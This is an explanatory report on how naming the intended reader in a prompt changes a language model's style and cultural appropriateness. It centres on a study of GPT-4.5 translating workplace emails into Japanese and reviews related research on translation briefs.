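# Audience cues in prompts: how naming the intended reader changes a language model's style and cultural appropriateness

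## What an audience cue is and what makes a text appropriate

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text in reply to a prompt. An audience cue is a short statement in the prompt that identifies the intended reader, such as "this email goes to a Japanese supervisor" or "the reader is ten years old". The cue does not change the task or specify a style. People add such cues to requests for translations, explanations and letters, hoping the model will fit its tone and wording to the reader.

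Translation shows the need for this most clearly. For *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025), American employees of a large technology company wrote emails like those they might send to a boss. In one, the sender greets the supervisor by first name, hopes the day is going well, and then asks for more time on a report: "I'm writing to request a two-day extension". The sender explains that a dashboard is out of date, apologizes for any inconvenience, thanks the supervisor for their support, and signs with just a first name.

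This message would seem normal in an American office, but a word-for-word Japanese translation would be accurate and impolite. Japanese business etiquette calls for the supervisor's family name with a job title, such as *kachō* (section chief), and for the writer's full name at the end. Announcing a request without softening it can sound abrupt from a subordinate. Closing with thanks before the supervisor has agreed treats the answer as settled. Modern systems translate somewhat less literally, but when Tenzer and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 only to translate, it still kept the first names and the advance thanks.

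### Audience cues and other prompts

A naive prompt states only the task, such as "translate this email into Japanese". A model's default output is what it writes when the prompt names no reader or culture. Most research compares this default with the output from a richer prompt, and the richer prompts are not interchangeable.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Audience cue | "The reader is a supervisor in Japan." | Who will read the text |
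| Role | "You are an experienced business translator." | What job the model is to do |
| User cue | "I am a supervisor in Japan." | Who is asking |
| Persona prompt | "Answer as if you were a supervisor in Japan." | Whose voice the model should take on |
| Forecasting prompt | "How would most supervisors in Japan answer this question?" | Whose answers the model should predict |
| Instruction stating norms | "Use the supervisor's family name and job title." | What the text should look like |

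User cues are easy to mistake for audience cues because the person asking is often also the reader. But the reader is often someone else, as when a manager in Osaka asks for help with a letter to a client in Texas and needs one that suits a reader in Texas. A persona prompt specifies the writer instead of the reader. In a hierarchical workplace, a text from a Japanese supervisor should sound quite different from a text to one. A forecasting prompt asks about a group, and the model can answer correctly in the same flat prose it uses for everything else. Researchers also use the term "cultural prompting" for adding a country or culture to a prompt to move the output towards it, which they mostly do with a persona prompt.

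Real prompts mix these ingredients. The middle condition in the email study, the audience-targeted prompt, names a US subordinate as sender and a Japanese supervisor as recipient. It also gives the model the role of a bilingual translator versed in Japanese etiquette and asks for a polite, respectful tone in line with Japanese norms. Any gain over the naive prompt should therefore be attributed to the combination, although Tenzer and colleagues describe the audience-targeted prompt as an easy addition of one line of cultural context. The study's longest version, the instructional prompt, adds a paragraph explaining Japanese norms for titles, opening and closing formulas, and avoiding direct refusals.

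### Speech acts, face and register

Explaining what is wrong with the literal translation requires a few terms from cross-cultural pragmatics, the study of how people in different cultures use and interpret language. A speech act is something a person does with words, such as requesting, refusing or apologising. Every language has these acts, but the conventions for performing them differ. Some are face-threatening acts, which put at risk a person's "face", the public self-image that people try to keep up. Making a request of a superior imposes on their time, refusing them denies their wish, and disagreeing with them questions their judgement. Apologising exposes the sender's own fault, and even thanking someone acknowledges a debt.

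Writers soften such acts through what pragmatics researchers call mitigation. "I was wondering if you could" is milder than "please send". Apologizing first or giving a reason also softens a request. Directness is separate from mitigation and refers to how openly writers state what they want. Readers can misjudge it in either direction. In an example from Tenzer and colleagues, a colleague asks a Japanese employee whether a report will be ready by five o'clock. The employee answers "it is possible" to signal doubt, but an American who takes the English literally understands it as a yes.

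Register is the level of formality in the wording, and English speakers rely on it heavily. In *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*, the translation scholar Christiane Nord (2006) points out that German and French speakers show the relationship through their choice of pronoun or verb form, and that West Europeans have great difficulty with the honorifics of Asian languages. Honorifics are a language's standard forms for expressing respect. In Japanese, they include the suffixes *-san* and *-sama* after a name, and *keigo*, a wider system of respectful and humble expressions used throughout a message.

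The English word "you" doesn't show whether the reader ranks above or below the writer, but a Japanese translation has to reflect their relative rank. A translator who sees only the English text must guess. An audience cue may therefore supply a fact that the source text lacks, as well as prompt the model to use what it has learned about Japanese etiquette.

In this report, a text is appropriate when people from the reader's culture judge that its politeness, directness and formality suit the situation. A text can also be too polite to be appropriate, such as a note to a close colleague written in the language of a formal petition.

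### Audience design and the translation brief

Sociolinguists had a theory of how people adjust their speech to their listeners long before language models existed. Allan Bell's *Language style as audience design* (1984) argues that style is mainly a speaker's response to an audience. Bell studied two public radio stations in New Zealand that shared studios and newscasters, but one had a higher-status audience. He counted how often four newscasters softened the *t* in words like "writer", so that it sounded like "rider". All four did so more often on the station with the lower-status audience. Since the newscasters, studios and kind of news were the same, the difference in audience was the likely cause.

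Speakers adjust their style most to the person they are addressing. In recordings that Bell reanalysed, a speaker of Hawaiian creole shifted three grammatical features towards standard English by an average of 62 percent when talking to an outside researcher, but by 29 percent when the researcher merely joined a group of the speaker's friends.

Speakers also adapt to what they expect of a listener. In an experiment by Beebe that Bell recounts, Thai speakers used more Chinese-influenced vowels with an ethnic Chinese listener, although this listener was a native speaker of standard Thai. By adapting to the listener's ethnicity, they made their speech less like the listener's own. A language model given an audience cue is always in a similar position, because it knows only the reader's label.

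Adapting to an audience does not require sounding like it. Newscasters on the higher-status station moved towards Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of England. Their listeners did not speak that way but regarded it as the model for broadcast speech. Similarly, an email to a Japanese supervisor should sound like it comes from a considerate subordinate, not another supervisor.

Bell later restated the theory in *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, where he lists eight objections from the sociolinguist Coupland and agrees with some of them. One is that the radio argument works by elimination. Another is that Bell gives too much weight to the audience and too little to the speaker. This objection also applies to prompts. An American employee may want to be polite to a Japanese boss and still come across as American, but a cue that names only the reader leaves out that wish.

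While Bell described what speakers do, Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer, who set out skopos theory in a book published the same year, addressed what translators ought to do. *Skopos* is Greek for purpose, and they held that a translation is good if it serves its purpose among its new readers, with closeness to the original coming second. Nord acknowledges in *Defining Translation Functions* that this is a norm, not a description of how translators generally work.

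To follow the norm, a translator must learn the purpose from somewhere, and Nord's name for the source is the translation brief: information from the client about the readers and about what the text is to do for them. Nord illustrates the underlying idea with a notice said to hang in a Swedish youth hostel. The manager wants quiet at night. The notice therefore begs Germans not to get up before six, Americans not to come home after two, Italians not to sing after ten and Swedes not to take girls up to the rooms. One purpose yields four texts. (It also yields four national stereotypes, a hazard that comes with the method.)

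Appropriateness depends on the purpose of a translation as well as the reader's nationality, and a brief may call for no adaptation. Nord separates instrumental translation, which has to work as a message on its own, from documentary translation, which informs readers about how the original worked. A Brazilian school report translated into German, for example, remains a Brazilian report, with a note on the marking system. Similarly, if a personnel department in Tokyo wanted to see how the American employee had actually addressed the boss, the first names would have to stay.

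Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, connect this tradition to language models. Adapting older translation systems to a new kind of text required specialised data and retraining, whereas a client can now write the requirements into a prompt. They list eight items that a specification, their word for a brief, may contain, and treat three as essential: the purpose, the target audience, and the style, register and tone. An audience cue alone specifies the target audience and leaves the model to infer the rest.

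### Three meanings of cultural fit

Studies of how well a model handles "culture" measure at least three things. Some test whether the model knows facts and norms, such as how a Japanese employee should address a section chief. Others test whether the model's values match those of a country's population. They give the model survey questions, often from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, and compare its scores with the population's on dimensions such as power distance, roughly the acceptance of unequal rank. A smaller group, which includes the email study, examines whether the writing itself is appropriate.

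In *Translating for Communicative Purposes across Cultural Boundaries*, Nord makes a similar distinction for human readers, between the knowledge a culture presupposes, its value systems and its conventions of behaviour.

Success on one measure does not carry over to the others. Tenzer and colleagues observe that a model could endorse high power distance in a questionnaire and still write a blunt email to a superior. A model may also use honorifics flawlessly while its survey answers resemble those of Americans. Models can know a norm and not apply it. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that language models pull translations towards a neutral style and do worse in non-Western languages, so politeness in the original can be lost. A model's survey answers are therefore weak evidence of how it will write emails, and a good score on an etiquette quiz is weak evidence of both its survey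 answers and its emails.

Most of these studies also use countries as proxies for cultures, because surveys and panels of raters are organized by country. But Tenzer and colleagues define culture as a group's learned habits, conventions and traditions, which need not follow national borders. A bank in Tokyo and a surf shop in Okinawa are both Japanese, but they may have different conventions. A finding that a text suits Japanese readers therefore means that it suits, on average, the people the researchers recruited.

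### The argument for short cues

The practical appeal of an audience cue is that the person who writes it need not know the reader's etiquette. Tenzer and colleagues recommend it on just those grounds. Behind the recommendation stands an argument with four premises:

1. The model knows the norms of the reader's culture.
2. It does not apply them unprompted.
3. Naming the reader makes it apply them.
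4. Further detail adds little.

"Knows" here means only that training has left the model able to produce the right forms. Even so, the first premise is safest for languages with a great deal of text online. Tenzer and colleagues limit their advice to such languages, and expect that less well-represented cultures will need fuller instructions or better-trained models. Two of them had earlier argued, with Rebecca Piekkari, that developers must train models in cultural competence because the training data are mostly English (summarised in LMU Munich's *New Correspondence in Nature*, 2024). A cue may be enough for Japanese, while a small minority language may need better training first, because a cue can't draw on knowledge the model lacks.

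The second premise is slightly overstated, because default output already adapts in part. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* reports that models give culturally distinct answers to the same prompt in different languages, so the language of the prompt is itself a weak cue. GPT-4.5 also dropped nearly all the English pronouns from its Japanese emails without being told to. The useful question is which habits of the source language remain.

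The whole argument depends on the third premise, which is the hardest to establish. If a text improves after a prompt names a Japanese supervisor, the improvement may come from naming that reader, from the request for politeness that came with it, from the translator role, or simply from the added context. Telling these apart requires a comparison in which only the named reader changes.

The fourth premise is the reason the cue can be short. The journal version of the email study, LMU Munich's *Prompting for Pragmatics* (2026), describes a threshold effect: stating the norms changed the wording further, but Japanese readers did not rate the result significantly higher than the version from the audience-targeted prompt. This does not establish that there is no difference. The premise also depends on the first. A model that has already learned the rules of Japanese business correspondence gains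 little from having them in the prompt, but a similar paragraph of rules could help a great deal for a culture about which the model has learned almost nothing.

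## How naming a Japanese supervisor changed translated emails

Tenzer and colleagues counted how the Japanese wording of their translated emails changed as the prompt grew richer, then asked Japanese readers how appropriate each version was. The wording changed a lot, but the ratings changed only a little. Both results matter to the argument for short cues, which holds only if the model applies the relevant norms once it knows who the reader is and the reader notices the difference.

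The study appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and as an article in *Management International Review* in August 2026. The counts and test results below come from the preprint.

### Five emails and three prompts

All five emails go from a subordinate to a supervisor. They are the request for a two-day extension, a refusal to attend a work event outside office hours, an objection to an unrealistic timeline, an apology for sending incorrect data and a note of thanks for approving a proposal. The content is fictional, but the American employees wrote as they would at work. Tenzer and colleagues picked these acts because each puts someone's face at risk and because American and Japanese writers tend to perform them differently. A prompt about culture therefore has plenty to change in these emails, which makes them a favorable test for it.

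GPT-4.5 translated each email once under each prompt, producing fifteen Japanese texts. The researchers set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it always pick the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt should give the same translation each time.

The naive prompt is seven words long, not counting the email, while the audience-targeted prompt is about a hundred. The longer prompt specifies the translator role, the sender and recipient, a polite tone, and culturally sensitive language that sounds natural to a Japanese speaker in a professional setting. The final instruction is to write a single, integrated email instead of translating line by line.

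The instructional prompt keeps all of this and adds a paragraph with instructions to address superiors by surname and title, open with a set phrase such as *osewa ni natte orimasu* (roughly "thank you for your continued support"), use honorific forms throughout, close with *yoroshiku onegai itashimasu*, and sign with the sender's full name. The added paragraph also describes Japan as a hierarchical, collectivist culture in which people communicate indirectly, avoid open refusals and apologize more often when they impose on a superior. It calls for softening language that protects both people's face, and for expressions of humility where they fit.

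The audience-targeted prompt never mentions surnames, so if they appear in the resulting translations, the model learned that convention in training. Job titles in the translations from the instructional prompt are weaker evidence of prior knowledge, because that prompt states the rule and gives two titles as examples.

### How the researchers coded the wording

To compare the versions, Tenzer and colleagues used a coding scheme by the linguists Juliane House and Dániel Kádár. The scheme starts from the head act, the words that actually perform the request or refusal. In the extension email, this is "I'm writing to request a two-day extension". Coders then sort the features of the head act and its surroundings into six categories:

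- **Alerters** are forms of address, such as a first name, a surname or a title. The researchers also counted the names in signatures here.
- **Perspective** is a matter of who appears as the person acting. "Could I borrow your notes?" centers on the speaker, and "Could you lend me your notes?" on the listener.
- **Level of directness** runs from an explicit statement of what the writer is doing, through phrases like "I must ask you to", down to a mild hint.
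- **Downgraders** soften the act, as "I was wondering if" does.
- **Upgraders** intensify it, as "terribly" does in "I am terribly sorry".
- **Supportive moves** are additional sentences around the head act, for example a reason for the request.

Upgraders can add pressure, but in a letter to a superior they mostly convey politeness by making an apology or thanks more emphatic. Tenzer and colleagues therefore expected the better-adapted translations to contain more of them.

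The lead author, a specialist in cross-cultural pragmatics, trained a Japanese research assistant in the coding scheme. They coded the English emails separately, then resolved their differences line by line. The assistant then coded the fifteen translations alone and flagged phrases that seemed peculiar to Japanese, and the two created extra codes for these, such as self-deprecation. The coding took about fifty hours. Because only one person coded the translations, we can't tell how closely a second coder would have agreed with her. This hardly matters for counting surnames, but identifying self-deprecation takes judgment.

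### What changed in the Japanese

The table shows the most informative counts, totaled across the five emails. The row for all downgraders sums nine codes.

| Feature | English original | Naive | Audience-targeted | Instructional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Phrases centered on the writer ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
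| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Attempts to secure agreement in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Apologies placed before an imposition | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| All downgraders | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Names changed most clearly. The English emails contain ten first names, one in each greeting and one in each signature. With the naive prompt, GPT-4.5 kept all ten and added *-san* or *-sama* to the supervisor's. With the audience-targeted prompt, it switched to surnames for both people, although the prompt doesn't mention names. This is the best evidence in the study that the model could already follow a norm that it didn't follow by default. With the instructional prompt, it added job titles and gave the senders' full names, so five first names reappear in the last column.

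The published extension email has placeholders instead of people's names. If a real email begins "Dear Kenji" and doesn't include his surname, a model would have to guess it or leave a gap. A user who wants the right form of address may therefore need to supply the surname along with the cue.

Pronouns followed a different pattern. Even under the naive prompt, the model left out nearly all of them, as Japanese writers usually do. Under each of the two richer prompts, it restored a single "I" in the apology email. This exception is subtle, since Japanese writers do refer to themselves explicitly when they accept full responsibility for a mistake, and neither prompt mentions pronouns. Tenzer and colleagues count perspective among the categories that changed step by step as predicted, but the naive prompt had already produced almost all of the change, and the rest was in one email.

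Intensifiers rose from 7 in the naive version to 12 in the audience-targeted version and stayed at 12 in the instructional one. They include adverbs that deepen an apology and *kongo tomo* ("from now on as well"), which extends thanks into the future. Tenzer and colleagues describe upgraders as increasing steadily across the prompts, but their totals for all three kinds of upgrader rose only once, from 7 in both the English and the naive version to 15 in the audience-targeted version, then fell slightly to 13 in the instructional one.

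The type of supportive moves changed more than their number. The advance thanks stayed only in the naive translations. In their place, the disagreement email under the audience-targeted prompt has the phrase *o-tesū o okake itashimasu ga*, an apology for the trouble the writer is about to cause. English writers in the sample never apologized this way. The naive translations already contained two such apologies, so even the default output was partly adapted.

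The predictions about directness and downgraders (softening phrases) were wrong. Tenzer and colleagues expected softening to increase with each prompt, but the audience-targeted translations contain the fewest downgraders of any version, including the English originals. The honorific passive, a respectful verb form that makes a request less imposing, appears three times in the naive translations, once in the audience-targeted ones and twice in the instructional ones. Self-deprecation increased only once the prompt called for humility. The audience-targeted emails were more polite probably because of their forms of address, stronger thanks and apologies, and lack of presumption, since they did not contain more softening phrases.

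Directness showed no clear trend, but there were too few data to reveal one reliably. Each email has roughly one head act, so each version has only four to six directness codes in total. The instructional prompt included the statement that Japanese communication is often indirect, so it is a little surprising that its translations include one explicit performative, the most direct form on the scale, while the naive translations include none.

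Tenzer and colleagues conclude that four of the six categories shifted stepwise in the predicted direction, but the counts are less regular. The default output already handled pronouns. The audience-targeted prompt added surnames and stronger apologies and removed the advance thanks. The paragraph of norms mainly added titles, full names and humility, all of which it mentioned. This is fairly good news for short prompts, because the model stopped using first names without being given a rule against them.

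### How Japanese readers rated the emails

For the second study, Tenzer and colleagues recruited fifty native speakers of Japanese through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Forty-one were women, and the average age was 44. Each person read all fifteen translations in a random order that never put two versions of the same email in a row. They did not see the English originals. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance.

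Participants rated each email on seven-point scales. Three items covered whether its politeness, directness and formality were appropriate and effective for the situation. Five more measured intention to comply, with statements such as "I intend to comply with the content of this email". The researchers averaged each group of items into one score, which gave 750 ratings of appropriateness and 750 of intention to comply. Because they combined the three appropriateness items, the results do not show whether participants noticed that directness had barely changed.

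Having everyone rate every version makes the comparison more sensitive, because a generous rater scores all three prompts generously and the effect cancels out. However, participants saw three versions of each email and could notice the differences, while a real supervisor sees only one. They also worked quickly, with a median time of 14 minutes, or less than a minute to read each email and answer eight items.

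| Measure | Naive | Audience-targeted | Instructional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Intention to comply (1 to 7) | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

The prompt made a statistically significant difference to both measures. Tenzer and colleagues then compared the prompts in pairs to find out which ones differed. Because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for significance. In the next table, the standard error indicates how much a difference would typically vary from one sample of raters to another. A corrected p-value below .05 usually counts as significant.

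| Comparison | Appropriateness: gain (standard error) | Corrected p | Compliance: gain (standard error) | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience-targeted over naive | 0.20 (0.06) | .008 | 0.13 (0.06) | .061 |
| Instructional over naive | 0.31 (0.08) | .002 | 0.23 (0.08) | .011 |
| Instructional over audience-targeted | 0.11 (0.07) | .330 | 0.10 (0.07) | .429 |

The audience-targeted prompt produced 0.20 points of the total 0.31-point gain in appropriateness, or about two thirds. This result is probably not due to chance, but it is small. Tenzer and colleagues call the audience-targeted translations "markedly more appropriate", which is strong wording for a 0.20-point gain on a seven-point scale.

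The naive translations also did better than one would expect from the rules of etiquette. They averaged 5.52, well above the midpoint of 4, even though they used first names and thanked the recipient in advance. Perhaps the readers found *-san* respectful enough, or perhaps people judging a stranger's email on a website are less demanding than a section chief would be. Either way, the longer prompts improved on default output that these readers usually found acceptable.

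The standard deviations do not support Tenzer and colleagues' claim that the readers' individual scores cluster more tightly with each richer prompt. For appropriateness they are 0.83, 0.91 and 0.84, so opinions were most divided about the audience-targeted versions and about equally divided over the other two. The compliance scores have the same pattern.

### Whether there is a threshold

The journal article describes the readers' response as a threshold effect, with no significant gain from spelling out the norms. The preprint instead reported that readers found the translations "increasingly appropriate" as the prompts became more detailed. The average ratings fit either description.

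The instructional prompt scored 0.11 higher than the audience-targeted one, with a standard error of 0.07. The ordinary 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.25, and the stricter correction that the study uses elsewhere widens it to about −0.06 to 0.28. Both intervals include zero, and both include 0.20, the gain from the audience-targeted prompt. So the norms may have added nothing, or they may have added as much as the audience-targeted prompt did.

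A threshold also implies that the first step was larger than the second, and this can be checked from the published figures. Let *a* be the gain from the naive to the audience-targeted prompt and *b* the gain from there to the instructional prompt. Since the same people rated everything, the two gains are not independent, but the standard error of the total gain, *a* + *b*, contains the missing information:

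Var(*a* − *b*) = 2 Var(*a*) + 2 Var(*b*) − Var(*a* + *b*)

The variance of the difference between the two gains is 2(0.06²) + 2(0.07²) − 0.08² = 0.0106, so its standard error is about 0.10. The first gain was larger than the second by 0.09, which is less than one standard error. If both steps had added the same amount, the audience-targeted prompt would have scored about 5.68 instead of 5.72.

To establish a threshold, the researchers would need an equivalence test. They would decide beforehand on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that all the plausible values lie within that limit. These data would fail such a test even with a generous limit of 0.20. If the true difference is 0.11 and other readers vary as much as these did, a larger sample of roughly two hundred raters would have a good chance of detecting it.

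The practical advice mostly still holds. Someone who knows nothing about Japanese etiquette can improve a translated email with the audience-targeted prompt, and the best estimate is that this gives most of the available improvement. But someone who already has a paragraph of rules has no reason to leave it out, since the instructional versions scored highest on both measures and pasting in a paragraph takes almost no effort.

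### The conflicting reports on compliance

The two versions of the study are harder to reconcile on compliance, meaning readers' willingness to do what the email asked. In the preprint, only the instructional prompt raised compliance significantly above the naive prompt. According to the journal abstract, which LMU Munich reproduces, both culturally informed prompts "significantly outperform the naive baseline". The same sentence also covers appropriateness and compliance together, so someone reading the abstract would naturally apply the claim to both, but in the preprint it is true only of appropriateness.

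The abstract may be loosely worded. A change in the analysis could also explain the difference, because whether the preprint's result was significant depends on how strictly one corrects for multiple comparisons. The test statistic for the audience-targeted prompt was *t* = 2.16 with 49 degrees of freedom. The uncorrected p-value is about .036, which would be significant, but a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons raises it to about .107, which would not.

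The preprint's corrected value of .061 matches neither calculation, although its other five corrected values are close to what the method should give. The .061 may be a misprint. The preprint also includes a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences in scores between people and between emails and gives a p-value of .206. The audience-targeted prompt may therefore have increased compliance, but this is not established.

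The meaning of compliance is also unclear for some of these emails. A supervisor can grant an extension or accept an objection to a timeline. A note of thanks gives the supervisor much less to comply with, but participants answered the same five items about it. Some may have been reporting general goodwill towards the sender.

### Which part of the prompt worked

Only eight of the hundred or so words in Tenzer and colleagues' audience-targeted prompt identify the sender and the recipient, so the gain of 0.20 is the effect of the whole prompt.

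Almost any part of the prompt could have produced the observed changes. A translator with a background in Japanese business etiquette might switch to surnames for any reader. Asking for a polite and respectful tone is an obvious way to get stronger apologies and thanks. The instruction to avoid a line-by-line rendering may have led the model to drop the advance thanks, which a more literal translation would keep. The eight words about sender and recipient may well explain most of the changes, but they may also explain none of them.

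Those eight words contain two facts about the reader, nationality and rank. An instruction to translate an email into Japanese already suggests a Japanese reader, so stating the nationality may have added little. Stating the rank may have added more, because the extension email only hints at it. The sender mentions a report that the recipient "asked me to put together", which could describe a superior or a colleague. If the cue helped, it may have done so mainly by making the hierarchy clear. A user could then get much of the benefit by writing "this is to my boss", without mentioning culture.

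Researchers could easily test each part of the prompt separately. They could start by adding only one sentence to the naive prompt, "The recipient is a Japanese supervisor". Further versions could change only the reader, for example to a Japanese colleague of equal rank or an American supervisor who reads Japanese. If the surnames and apologies appeared or disappeared when the reader changed, the cue would be responsible. Researchers could also remove one part of the full prompt at a time. Translations take little effort to produce, and counting surnames and intensifiers would show which versions were worth testing with human readers.

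In *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation*, Fong and Hayashi came closer to this design by testing a line about formality and a line about culture and audience separately. Neither line raised the scores in business dialogues, although the researchers used a much smaller model and relied mainly on an automatic measure.

The question also matters to developers of translation tools. Tenzer and colleagues suggest that these tools could offer a simple "culture-aware" switch, and developers would have to decide what text it adds to the prompt.

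### How far the findings extend

Each measure has 750 ratings, but they cover only fifteen texts, five for each prompt, so the total can make the evidence seem more extensive than it is. The main tests treat the fifty readers as a sample from a larger population, so they indicate what other Japanese readers might think of these same emails but provide much weaker evidence about other emails. The mixed-effects model partly addresses this by giving each email its own baseline, but it still assumes that a prompt helps every email equally. The reported averages pool all five emails, so a large improvement in one or two could account for the whole effect.

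The model also translated each email only once with each prompt. A temperature of 0 makes that translation repeatable, but it may not be typical of how the model responds to similar prompts. A slightly different wording, such as "Put this email into Japanese", might have produced a different greeting. Testing several paraphrases of each prompt would show how much of the difference between conditions comes from the prompts' content and how much from their exact wording.

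The study used a February 2025 preview of GPT-4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Tenzer and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly, and weaker ones to show larger effects. That is plausible, because a stronger model may adapt to a superior based on the email alone, without a cue. But a weaker model may have learned less about Japanese etiquette, in which case a cue might change its output less.

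The effect in other languages is just as uncertain. English-to-Japanese translation has ample training data and involves a large, well-documented difference in manners. In *How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?*, 132 Czech readers judged translations from Spanish and preferred those from simple prompts to those from detailed ones.

The readers were also standing in for supervisors. They needed Japanese as their first language and a good record on Prolific, but no management experience. The sample item in the body of the preprint begins "As a supervisor, I would be satisfied with this email", but the appendix lists the items without "As a supervisor", so it isn't certain how firmly participants had the role in mind. Participants also reported what they thought they would do, which Tenzer and colleagues acknowledge is no substitute for observing real behavior. An actual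 supervisor would know the sender, and might expect different manners from an American in another office than from a Japanese employee down the hall.

### Changes to the sender's meaning

Neither study checked whether the adapted emails kept the sender's meaning. In the English request for an extension, the writer apologizes for any inconvenience but attributes the delay to the outdated dashboard and accepts no blame. The translation from the instructional prompt adds *watashi no kakunin-busoku*, "my failure to check properly".

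Under the coding scheme, this counts as a success because the self-deprecation brings the email closer to Japanese norms. A Japanese supervisor may well take it as routine modesty. But the sender has admitted to a mistake in a language they may not be able to read. The fifty readers could not object to this because they never saw the English. A translation could earn a higher rating for appropriateness by admitting something the sender had not. An American employee would do well to ask for a literal translation back into English before sending such an email.

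## What longer prompts add: briefs, stated norms and worked examples

Adding a paragraph about Japanese etiquette to the prompt did little to raise the ratings of the translated emails, but other kinds of extra text may help more. A translation brief gives facts about the situation, such as why someone wants the translation and where it will appear. A stated norm gives the rule to follow, and a worked example shows the rule applied.

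### Translation briefs

Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, tested briefs on four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translated each one into Chinese under four types of prompt:

- **Baseline:** a naive prompt that asks only for a translation into simplified Chinese.
- **Role:** the model is an expert translator of Spanish editorials and should produce an accurate, fluent and stylistically appropriate text.
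- **Context:** two sentences about the editorial, for example that it concerns Meta's abuse of market dominance at a time of tighter EU regulation.
- **Brief:** the role and the context together, plus an audience (Chinese readers interested in international current affairs) and a purpose (to convey the author's opinion and arguments accurately).

Lai and Li wrote every prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, which gave twelve translations per type. Two annotators with professional experience marked the errors separately and then settled their disagreements. Each translation started with 10 points and lost 0.1 for a minor error, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.5 for a major one.

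| Measure | Baseline | Role | Context | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score (out of 10) | 7.84 | 8.35 | 8.30 | 8.66 |
| Major style errors per translation | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Awkward phrases, total | 38 | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| Unidiomatic phrases, total | 38 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Mistranslations, total | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| BLEU (automatic metric) | 48.80 | 48.28 | 48.37 | 46.59 |

The brief raised the score by 0.82 points, of which 0.75 came from preventing 1.5 major style errors per translation. The number of awkward, badly built phrases halved, apparently because the model knew the genre and the readers, but it used just as many expressions that a Chinese editorial writer wouldn't choose.

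It's hard to tell how much the audience line contributed, because it appears only in the brief, alongside everything else. The role alone, a single sentence that doesn't mention the reader, raised the score by 0.51 points, over half of the brief's improvement. The context alone raised it by 0.46. If those gains added up, a prompt with both would have scored 8.81, more than the brief did. The two gains probably overlap, so the audience and purpose may still have helped, but the results can be explained without them.

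Longer prompts may cause more mistranslations. The baseline had none, and each longer prompt had three. Added context can't be the whole explanation, because the role prompt contains no context and had as many as the others. Nine errors are also too few to rule out chance. If mistranslations were equally likely under all four prompts, the baseline would still have none of the nine about one time in thirteen.

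The brief beat the baseline in all twelve pairings of an article with a prompt language, an advantage Lai and Li call statistically robust. But the prompt language hardly affected the scores, so the twelve pairings are closer to four articles counted three times each. With each article counted once, even a perfect four out of four gives a p-value of .125, above the usual .05 threshold. The consistency is encouraging, but four editorials from one newspaper are too few to confirm the advantage.

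Kayano and Sugawara used more texts and found a smaller benefit. They took statements of corporate philosophy from the investor reports of 33 Japanese companies, one per industry, and compared five English versions of each: the company's official translation, Google Translate, GPT-4o with a minimal prompt, GPT-4o with a specification, and the Google Translate version revised by GPT-4o with the same specification. The specification described the source, the audience, the tone and the purpose, which was to appeal to global investors.

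Eighteen native English speakers, most with degrees in fields such as finance or accounting, ranked the versions by overall appeal. They preferred the specified version to the minimal-prompt version, but the effect was small (0.13, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium). Two bilingual evaluators also counted errors, weighting style most heavily. One gave the specified version a better error score than the minimal one (0.70 against 1.04, where lower is better), while the other scored the two almost the same (1.29 against 1.28).

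Kayano and Sugawara emphasize that the specified versions beat the official translations. GPT-4o with the minimal prompt beat the official translations too, so the specification doesn't fully explain the result. The ranking also somewhat favored the specified versions. Readers judged appeal, which the prompt had specified, and never saw the Japanese, so they couldn't have marked down a version for improving on the company's actual statement.

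### Early results with GPT-4

Early evidence on giving chatbots briefs was thin and mixed. In *Optimizing Machine Translation through Prompt Engineering*, Yamada (2023) asked GPT-4 to translate a Japanese idiom about friends who have eaten rice from the same pot, meaning people who have shared hardships. With no further instructions, it wrote "We ate rice from the same pot." Yamada then specified a general English-speaking audience and asked for three versions. One kept the pot of rice, and the other two were "We have been through thick and thin together" and "We've broken bread together."

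Something other than the named audience may have caused the change. Under "purpose", Yamada had told the model to use natural expressions that people unfamiliar with Japanese culture could understand, which is close to telling it not to translate the idiom literally. Yamada also asked for three versions, which gave the model three chances to find a good one, compared with one under the simple prompt.

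Yamada went further with a sentence comparing a woman's voice to that of Hibari Misora, a celebrated Japanese singer. The prompt explained dynamic equivalence, a translation strategy that aims to give new readers the same reaction as the original readers, and gave an example. In its three versions, GPT-4 replaced Misora with Judy Garland, Billie Holiday and Ella Fitzgerald. Such a substitution might improve an advertisement but would be a factual error in a biography, so a prompt that allows this much freedom also needs to state the translation's purpose clearly.

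A year later, Sui He (2024), in *Prompting ChatGPT for Translation*, found no benefit from a brief. GPT-4 translated a popular science article about time travel into Chinese, and four university lecturers graded the results out of 10 without knowing which came from a machine. Translations from the basic prompt and the brief both averaged 4.5. Telling the model that it was a popular science translator raised the average to 5.75, while the published human translation received 7.5. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, cite this experiment as evidence for briefs, but the lecturers' grades don't support that.

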